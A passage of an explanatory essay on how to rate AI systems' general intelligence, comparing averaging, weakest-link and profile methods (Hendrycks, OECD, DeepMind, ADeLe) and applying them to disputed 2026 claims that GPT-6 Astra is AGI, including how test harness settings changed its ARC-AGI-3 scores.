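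Since percentiles are only ranks, one could instead compare the system's average score with people's average scores. Suppose that people's scores on each ability follow a bell curve, and that any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The system's ten percentiles then correspond to an average of about 1.09 standard deviations above the human mean. People's own averages vary less than their scores on single abilities, because their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out:

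standard deviation of people's averages = √((1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10) ≈ 0.74

The system's average is therefore 1.09 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.5 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, or about the 93rd percentile. By this version of the mean, the system is Expert instead of Competent. Few people have an average that high, even though many people beat the system at its two worst abilities.

The best rule depends on whether one ability can replace another. If a company uses a system for ten separate jobs and finds another way to do those the system handles badly, an average weighted by how often each job comes up is reasonable. If every job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one may determine whether the system is useful. For example, an assistant that plans a month-long project well but forgets the plan overnight can't carry the project out.

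### Unevenness between similar tasks

A system can also be uneven within one ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), describes chatbots that answer one question correctly and then confidently get a very similar one wrong. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already called this kind of unevenness "jagged intelligence." Gans cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

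Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The supports are questions the model can answer, and between them it has to guess from the nearest ones, so long spans are dangerous. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans. The average span underfoot is

(2 × 2 + 8 × 8) ÷ 10 = 6.8 metres

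Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's average. With twice as many supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span a walker is standing on falls to 3.4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but walkers still spend 80 per cent of their time on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this is why users keep running into surprising failures even as models' test scores rise.

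This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of any chatbot. The gap between 5 and 6.8 arises because the engineer counts each span once, however long it is. A test whose questions were chosen the way users choose theirs would not have this bias. But many tests contain whatever questions their makers could easily write and score, so some probably have it.

In Gans's model, an AI system that nobody should use blindly can still be valuable to users who can tell where it is reliable, because they can use it only for those tasks. Knowing where a system works can therefore be worth more to its users than better average performance. A rating for "reasoning" or "language" gives them little of this knowledge, since it is itself an average over many tasks.

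### Ten domains with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues rate a system by adding up its scores in ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to go together. A system scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains.

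| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has parts that are scored separately. Storing long-term memories, for example, has 4 points for linking unrelated things, such as a face and a name, 3 for remembering the gist of a story or film, and 3 for exact recall. In a typical question, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. Both models scored zero for storage. For retrieving memories, both got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

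A system gets no extra credit for exceeding the adult standard. A model that solved famous open problems in mathematics would get the same 10 points as GPT-5, so its extra skill couldn't make up for a bad memory. In the invented example, by contrast, two scores at the 99th percentile helped raise the mean. Stockfish would score close to zero because the test has no points for chess.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and acknowledge that others could be reasonable. The choice matters a good deal for GPT-5. It earned about 97 per cent of the points in the first three domains, which depend most on schooling, and 40 per cent in the other seven. If the first three had a combined weight of w, its total would be

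total = 0.97 × w + 0.40 × (1 − w)

With equal weights, w is 0.3 and the total is 57 per cent. The total would be 74 per cent if w were 0.6 and 46 per cent if w were 0.1. No weighting could put GPT-4 ahead, though, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. A total like this is therefore better evidence of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than of how close either model is to AGI.

A rule based on the lowest domain would have missed this progress, since both models would score 0. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits the lowest score better than a sum. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia and could do much less than its total suggests. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

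*A Definition of AGI* describes "capability contortions", in which developers use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. A chatbot that can't store memories may reread all its notes before each answer. This works for an afternoon, but it takes a lot of computation and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can similarly cover for unreliable recall. Such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is, but sometimes they are adequate substitutes for the missing ability. A person with a poor memory and a good diary may do a job well enough to satisfy an employer who judges only the results.

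The definition is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model and different graders may reach different totals. This makes the test harder to train for but less exact than a score like "57%" suggests. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so models released after GPT-5 have no official score.

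### A threshold in every family of tests

The strictest common rule requires a system to pass in every area. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a scale of "Autonomous AI", or AAI, that works this way. It sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction. A system's result in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family:

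F(family) = lowest score on any set of tests in the family

To reach a level, a system must meet that level's threshold in every family, and still meet it when the evaluators change the tests slightly. If a system scores 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3 on three sets of reasoning tests, its result for reasoning is 0.3, the lowest of the three. With a threshold of 0.5, the system fails the level even if it gets perfect scores on everything else.

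This rule prevents a developer from hiding a weakness behind strengths. Unlike the "most tasks" rule of Levels of AGI, it also makes a claimed level easy to disprove, since one failed threshold is enough. But adding tests can only lower a system's AAI level or leave it unchanged, so evaluators who use different tests may assign different levels, and those who use more tests will tend to assign lower ones.

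Chance errors have a similar effect. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten families and each family has one set of tests, which the system passes 95 per cent of the time. Its chance of passing all ten sets is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. With five sets per family it has to pass 50, and the chance falls to 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. An evaluator would need very reliable tests, or a rule that allows for error, to avoid failing systems that are good enough.

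The scale runs from AAI-0, for narrow systems that need human oversight at every step, to AAI-4, which Chojecki labels "AGI" and also compares to "superintelligent" performance. To reach AAI-4, a system must keep improving itself across diverse tests without human help, which is quite different from matching a well-educated adult. Chojecki doesn't set numerical thresholds for the levels or score any system, so GPT-5 can't be placed on the scale. Chojecki also treats the list of separate results as more basic than the level.

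### Nine separate scales from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI abilities on nine separate scales and doesn't combine them into one rating. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (Level 1) to reproducing every aspect of the human ability (Level 5). The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best systems of November 2024.

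| Scale | Level | Systems that illustrate the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Large language models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based programs for planning and checking |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
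| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system had this profile, because each rating belongs to whichever kind of AI was best at that ability. According to OECD's *From PISA to AI*, large language models were only at Level 1 for problem solving, below rule-based programs, because they made things up and were easily confused. Different systems can also earn the same level on one scale in different ways. GPT-4o and AIBO, a robot dog, were both at Level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o earned it through its good memory for conversations, although it had no body. AIBO has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems.

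The ratings therefore describe the state of AI technology, which makes them useful to a government planning its schools but of little use to a buyer judging a particular product. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But nine specialised systems could each reach Level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. The OECD notes that skills from narrow applications may be hard to combine in one system.

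Since every rating is 2 or 3, the profile looks even for a technology that people call jagged. The OECD acknowledges that this evenness comes largely from how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones, so current systems nearly always fall in the middle. The same level on two scales therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to people at both.

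Levels on different scales correspond only loosely, as the problem of made-up answers shows. AI overcomes this problem at Level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory. But the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge critically, which would help prevent the problem, already appears at Level 3 on the scale for metacognition. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the two scales on this point in later versions.

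Each level's description covers several skills, so assigning a level also requires a rule for combining them. The OECD's experts placed language models on the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 for language. The models handled many languages and had wide knowledge, but they reasoned poorly, invented facts and couldn't learn as they went. They received Level 3 because a system needs only "most aspects" of a level. Elsewhere, the OECD says a rating means that AI can reproduce *all* aspects of an ability up to that level. Under that stricter rule, the language rating would presumably have been 2.

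The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 that would include "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. By June 2026, it had announced a new measure of jobs on the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, but had posted no revised ratings there. The published levels are therefore two years old and almost certainly too low for several abilities.

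### Comparing a profile with a job

The new measure, the "AI Capability Gap", combines the nine ratings into one number for each occupation. The OECD (2026) estimated the level of each ability that an occupation requires and calculated the gap between those requirements and what AI can do. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities the job needs.

An example from OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* shows the idea. Adapting lessons to different students' needs takes about Level 5 in language, Level 5 in social interaction and Level 4 in problem solving. AI was at 3, 2 and 2. One simple way to measure the gap is to add up the shortfalls and ignore any surplus:

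gap = (5 − 3) + (5 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 7

The published index may use a more complicated formula. Ignoring surpluses makes sense here because extra skill with language wouldn't help a robot lift a patient. A shortfall of two levels in one ability still counts the same in the total as a shortfall of one level in each of two abilities, even though the steps on these scales aren't necessarily equal.

The index covers about 900 occupations. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives figures for several groups:

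| Group of occupations | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Law; education | 5.8 each |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks and data entry workers are at or near zero. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, many more jobs would be close to zero, including some in computing, mathematics and finance. The only published ratings date from 2024, so this scenario may describe the present better than the table does.

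A gap of zero doesn't mean that a job will disappear. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the effects on work also depend on costs, regulation and how employers organise tasks. Because the ratings combine the best results of many systems, an employer might need a language model, a vision system and a robot working together to do a job with a zero gap. The OECD considers its indicators too broad for judging specific applications.

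Unlike the overall ratings discussed so far, the job index does account for how an ability's importance depends on the work. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with a poor sense of rhythm loses a point whether it is used for drumming or bookkeeping, but a gap calculated for bookkeeping can leave rhythm out.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, divides general intelligence into ten faculties but, unlike Levels of AGI, has no overall level. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

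To assess a system, evaluators would first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in its training data. They should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons that have little to do with the faculty. Some should be easy for people, because AI systems often fail at such tasks. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

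The evaluators would then give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults and show on one chart the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns. A system that scores below the median person on at least one faculty probably struggles with some real tasks. One that scores above the median on all ten faculties probably does well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

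These patterns nearly bring back a single level, set by the weakest faculty. The invented system from earlier would belong to the first group because of its 40 and its 10, and so would most people. If each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the share of people above the median on all n faculties is 1 ÷ (n + 1). For ten faculties, this is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A system that just reached the median on all ten would be average at each, but about nine in ten people would fall below the median on at least one.

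This doesn't make it a bad standard for AI, because an AI system might lack a faculty almost entirely, while a person who is slightly below average at paying attention can still do it. A more natural requirement might be that the system's worst faculty is at least as good as a typical person's worst. If ten faculties are measured, a typical person's worst would be well below the 50th percentile.

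The score for a single faculty still combines different abilities. Memory, for instance, includes knowing facts, remembering particular events and remembering to do something later. A chatbot could know more facts than anyone in the sample and remember nothing of yesterday's conversation, and its memory score would depend on how the evaluators combined the two. Burnell and colleagues mention simple averaging and more sophisticated statistical models but don't choose between them. Hendrycks and colleagues make storing new memories a separate domain, so the chatbot's weakness would show up as a zero in that domain.

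The choice of which abilities to measure matters as much as how evaluators calculate the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as one of ten domains. Burnell and colleagues don't give it a separate domain, because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it across all of their domains. Two of the OECD's scales require a physical body. A very slow chatbot would look weak in Hendrycks's profile, possibly normal in Burnell's, and incapable of much of the OECD's.

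The profile is also still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary systems because good private tests don't exist for much of it. In March 2026, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that Burnell and colleagues list as having the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Rating the tasks as well as the system

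A profile is more useful if it can predict how a system will do on a task nobody has tried yet. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, areas of knowledge, and other features that make a question harder. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question's demands on every scale. A system's score for an ability is the level of demand at which its success rate drops to about half.

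Suppose a question requires Level 4 reasoning and Level 2 knowledge. System A has Level 3 reasoning and Level 5 knowledge, while System B has Level 5 reasoning and Level 3 knowledge. Both average 4, so an overall rating would predict the same result for each. Their separate levels predict that A will probably fail, because its reasoning is below Level 4, and that B will probably succeed.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. For GPT-4o and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a predictor that used the demand ratings predicted with about 88 per cent accuracy whether the model would answer a given question correctly. If a model gets 75 per cent of questions right, always predicting success is right 75 per cent of the time, so 88 per cent accuracy would roughly halve the errors. The demand ratings also gave better predictions than methods that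 learned directly from the text of the questions when the tasks and tests were unfamiliar, which is the case that matters most to a buyer whose own work isn't on any test.

These results cover only single questions with answers that someone can mark. A month-long project is harder to rate in advance because its demands may change along the way. But ADeLe shows that separate ratings can contain usable information that averaging removes.

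### Choosing between a profile and a level

A profile shows weaknesses and lets readers apply their own weights. It can also put narrow and general systems on one chart, although a chart of broad abilities may hide what a narrow system is good at. The OECD rates rule-based planners at Level 2 for problem solving, despite their superhuman performance in areas such as logistics, because they can't handle other problems. On a chart of specific tasks, the same planners would score very high on one task and at the bottom on all the others.

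Burnell and colleagues consider it essential to test a system on the work it will do before putting it to use, even when a profile of its faculties is available. They expect profiles to help mainly with explaining failures, and point out that evaluators still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

The main advantage of a single level is that it can trigger action. Ten percentiles can do so only after someone chooses a rule for combining them, and that choice raises the same disagreements about means and minimums.

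A trigger doesn't need to use an overall level, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. Its examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Each trigger concerns one ability or one effect, so a system's weakness in an unrelated ability, such as a sense of rhythm, can't delay it. Anthropic's separate danger thresholds have the same advantage. But people have to foresee which abilities will matter, while an overall level might draw attention to a system whose dangers nobody had thought of.

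An overall figure is a particularly unreliable measure of how far away AGI is. The invented system is ahead of the median person in eight of ten abilities, but that doesn't make it 80 per cent of the way there, because its usefulness depends on how often tasks need the other two. If each task needs three of the ten abilities, chosen at random, 47 per cent of tasks avoid both weak ones, and this falls to 22 per cent if each task needs five.

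How long the remaining progress will take depends on which abilities are weak. If the two weak abilities are hearing and drawing, developers might fix them by adding existing parts, but if they are learning and long-term memory, the solution might require a discovery that nobody can schedule. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for storing memories stayed at 0, and extending that trend would never produce an AGI. The total rose by 30 points over the same period, a pace that would cover the remaining 43 points in about three more years.

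## Classifying GPT-6 Astra by levels and by the binary test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

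Brockman gave a longer explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but people had their own, blurry definitions. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. This prediction is as much about people's opinions as about Astra, and it would be hard to disprove.

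Huang's claim was simpler but no better supported. TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, because of the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. AGI can't have arrived both times by the same standard. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang credited Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, which doesn't make the claim false but is a good reason to ask for evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

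Other researchers were mostly sceptical, for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is probably right, but a few such failures would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that nobody could show that Astra was AGI without a stable definition. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system that could do whatever an experienced researcher can do would meet many definitions of AGI, so his criticism depends heavily on the claim that Astra isn't creative.

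### What the test scores measure

Since neither executive had named a test or threshold, AGI Society collected Astra's published results. Four of them show how much the scores differ:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks in ordinary computer software | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automate business processes | 41.4% |
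| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% in the standard test setup, 99.9% in an adapted one |

These percentages aren't percentiles of people. A test score shows what share of the available marks a model earned, while a level depends on what share of people it outperforms. Suppose that office workers took AutomationBench and their scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Astra's 41.4 per cent could then put it at very different levels:

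| Workers' average score (invented) | Share of workers Astra outperforms | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | Expert |
| 35% | 74% | Competent |
| 60% | 3% | Emerging |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no human score for AutomationBench, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth. It does show that Astra was well ahead of other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 18.1 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent.

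The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so a model that completed seven of the ten steps in every task would score 70 per cent without finishing a single task. The figure also covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

A low score can therefore be excellent if the test is very hard, and a nearly perfect score can be ordinary. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so a score of 99.9 per cent on it does not show superhuman ability. A similar score on FrontierMath Tier 4 probably exceeds what almost any individual mathematician could achieve, because the problems come from many specialised fields.

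The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a comparison of saved copies of OpenAI's announcement, which found that five figures had changed after publication. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, dropped from 87.8 to 78 per cent.

Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its broad test results should presumably also call three of Anthropic's models AGI. In OpenAI's results, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The three Anthropic models scored higher, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

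### Comparing Astra with people on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides the most useful human comparison. Its puzzles are turn-based games in which a player has to explore, plan, discover the goal and learn how things behave. The score depends on both whether a model finishes and how many actions it needs.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, compared Astra with about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

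This doesn't mean that Astra outperformed 96 per cent of people. On any one level, it might have beaten 55 per cent of the people who finished, or 99 per cent. The baseline also excludes players who didn't finish. If f is the share of players who finish a level, then a system that beats the median finisher outperforms at least this share of all players:

1 − f ÷ 2

If 60 per cent (an invented figure) of players finish a game level, the system outperforms at least 70 per cent of players, which is enough for Competent. The comparison would show Expert performance only on game levels that at most a fifth of players could finish.

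The players were ordinary adults, while Levels of AGI measures systems against adults who have the relevant skill. This difference matters less here than it would for translation or law, because nobody had practised these games. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra is at least Competent at learning this kind of game.

The result surprised the test's makers, who had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they could solve a game. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. The organization defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that ability, since they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

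### How the test setup changes the answer

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model with different software around it. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that it can keep using them. ARC Prize tested both setups at several levels of reasoning effort:

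| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The setup affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored higher in the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

OpenAI already knew that these settings mattered. In July 2026, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Yet the launch announcement for Astra compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard setup. With the standard setup for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which The Next Web rightly calls an enormous jump too.

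Other developers have found larger effects. Strands Agents, whose software helps models carry out long tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with that software, compared with 30.16 per cent in the standard setup. If a nearly perfect score made a system AGI, Opus 5, which came out in July, would also qualify when run with this software.

Both setups have good arguments behind them. A person playing one of these games remembers earlier thoughts, so discarding a model's reasoning seems to handicap the model. But the standard setup treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapted score is closer to what a customer would get from the finished product.

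Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they can do, which favours using the adapted score if the level is assigned to the model and its software together. In the standard setup, Astra missed more than a third of the available marks, so the case for rating it Competent at the games is much weaker. Brockman would probably object to treating the added software as a crutch. In the Stratechery interview, he says that whether a system remembers things through its internal weights or through notes on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt.

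By November 2026, the adapted setup could no longer distinguish the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. In the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It improved on GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the standard setup and 0.1 in the adapted one.

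### What the binary test says

Astra is general by most criteria for separating narrow from general systems. Its purpose is broad, since OpenAI sells it for programming, research, office work and personal errands. Its range is also broad, since OpenAI's announcement includes tests of subjects as different as mechanical design, medicine and reading sheet music. Astra also meets the learning criterion within a session, because it can work out the rules of a game without being told them.

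The EU AI Act would almost certainly class it as a general-purpose model. Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, as Brockman told Stratechery. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is a rough assumption, the time needed to reach even the Act's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be

10²⁵ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

That is about three days, and large training runs usually take months.

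Astra's classification is less certain under stricter criteria for learning. Astra can keep notes during a long programming job and search its earlier work, but this isn't continuous learning as ISO/IEC defines it. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. Astra fails that standard, although in ARC-AGI-3 it usually needed fewer actions than the typical player.

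The binary test can't support the claim that AGI arrived in September 2026, however, because earlier chatbots also pass most versions of it. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which would put its arrival several years before Huang's announcement. To claim that Astra is AGI and its predecessors weren't, one needs a standard of performance as well as breadth.

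### Placing Astra in the Levels of AGI table

Levels of AGI supplies such a standard. To be a Competent AGI, Astra would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's announcement includes more than 30 capability results for Astra, but its tables compare Astra only with other AI models. About a third of the results concern coding or cybersecurity, and none is mainly a test of social intelligence, which is on Morris and colleagues' suggested list of abilities.

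Some comparisons with people are still possible. On GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, Astra scored 96 per cent, while experts average about 70 according to Romero and colleagues. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Astra reaches the 90th and 99th percentiles when

Expert: σ ≤ (96 − 70) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 20 points

Exceptional: σ ≤ (96 − 70) ÷ 2.33 ≈ 11 points

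Astra is therefore very likely Competent at these questions and quite possibly Expert.

Astra's record in mathematical research supports a higher level. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Very few mathematicians have results like these, although a system that can improve a famous bound isn't necessarily as strong in every branch of mathematics.

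| Task | Human comparison | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games, adapted setup | Median of the players who finished each level | At least Competent, compared with the public |
| PhD-level science questions | Average of experts | Competent, possibly Expert |
| Problems about prime numbers | Best earlier results | Exceptional or higher on these problems |
| Using computer software; business processes | None in the announcement | Unknown |
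| Social intelligence | None in the announcement | Unknown |

Astra clearly meets the standard for Emerging AGI and may well be Competent, which is the rating Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* gives it. But three favourable comparisons, two of them in mathematics and science, can't show that Astra matches skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and nobody has done the measurements that would.

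Evaluators could draw 100 tasks at random from a large agreed list, instead of testing every task, and compare Astra with skilled adults on each. If Astra reached the human median on 97 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole list would run from about 91 to 99 per cent. That would satisfy even a rule that "most" means 90 per cent. Published benchmarks can't replace this sample, because their makers favour tasks that a computer can score.

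Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a much shorter list of ten substantially different tasks, and would regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society. Levels of AGI has no such explicit list or pass mark. After Huang's post, Marcus complained that it offered "no evidence and no definitions" and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that independent critics keep changing the standard. Marcus had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Forrester's first objection is reasonable if the question is whether Astra matches a typical person, but an easier test wouldn't make up for missing results.

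Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids. AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra wrote the proof in a form that a computer can check, and verified it. That work counts towards Astra's level, but discovering the proof doesn't, just as AlphaGo Zero's wins don't raise the level of the older program that played Lee Sedol. The proof alone can't show whether the internal model is AGI, because it concerns only one kind of task.

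### Criteria for settling AGI claims

Much of this dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) therefore grades definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. Its framework, published in June before Astra's release, has six criteria. On five of them, a definition is marked low, partial or high for how well it could settle a public dispute. The sixth is an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule.

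The table gives assessments of two families of definitions. The first calls a system AGI if it outperforms people on many cognitive tasks. The second concerns economic work, with OpenAI's charter as its example.

| Criterion | Outperforming people on many tasks | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluators could agree on the result of a test | Partial | Partial |
| The definition requires breadth | Low | Partial |
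| It makes clear whether the system must act autonomously | Low | Partial |
| It specifies the people or standard for comparison | Low | Partial |
| The rule keeps the same meaning over time | Unstable | Partial |

The first family does worst because its supporters can choose both the tasks and the people after seeing the results. The charter at least names human workers and "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which occupations count or how much supervision the system may have.

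Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only under the first family of definitions. It fails under the family that places systems in a table of capabilities, which includes Levels of AGI. It also fails under definitions based on psychological tests and those based on how efficiently a system learns. Under the economic family, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI can replace workers, and a sixth position rules out a yes-or-no verdict.

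These verdicts depend on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in ARC's annual competition solved only 24 per cent of its private puzzles. Astra's results make the verdict on learning efficiency much less secure, although ARC Prize still does not give Astra the label. One person chose the definitions and assigned all the marks, so another assessor might reach different verdicts.

Levels of AGI meets some of the criteria better than others. It requires breadth, specifies which people to compare a system with and grades autonomy separately. But it has no fixed task list or pass mark, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether Astra is Competent without either being wrong. A system's level could also change as a benchmark grows, unless evaluators record which version they used. Levels of AGI comes from Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. That doesn't make it wrong,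 but an independent body would be a better judge of a claim with money at stake.

### When money depended on AGI

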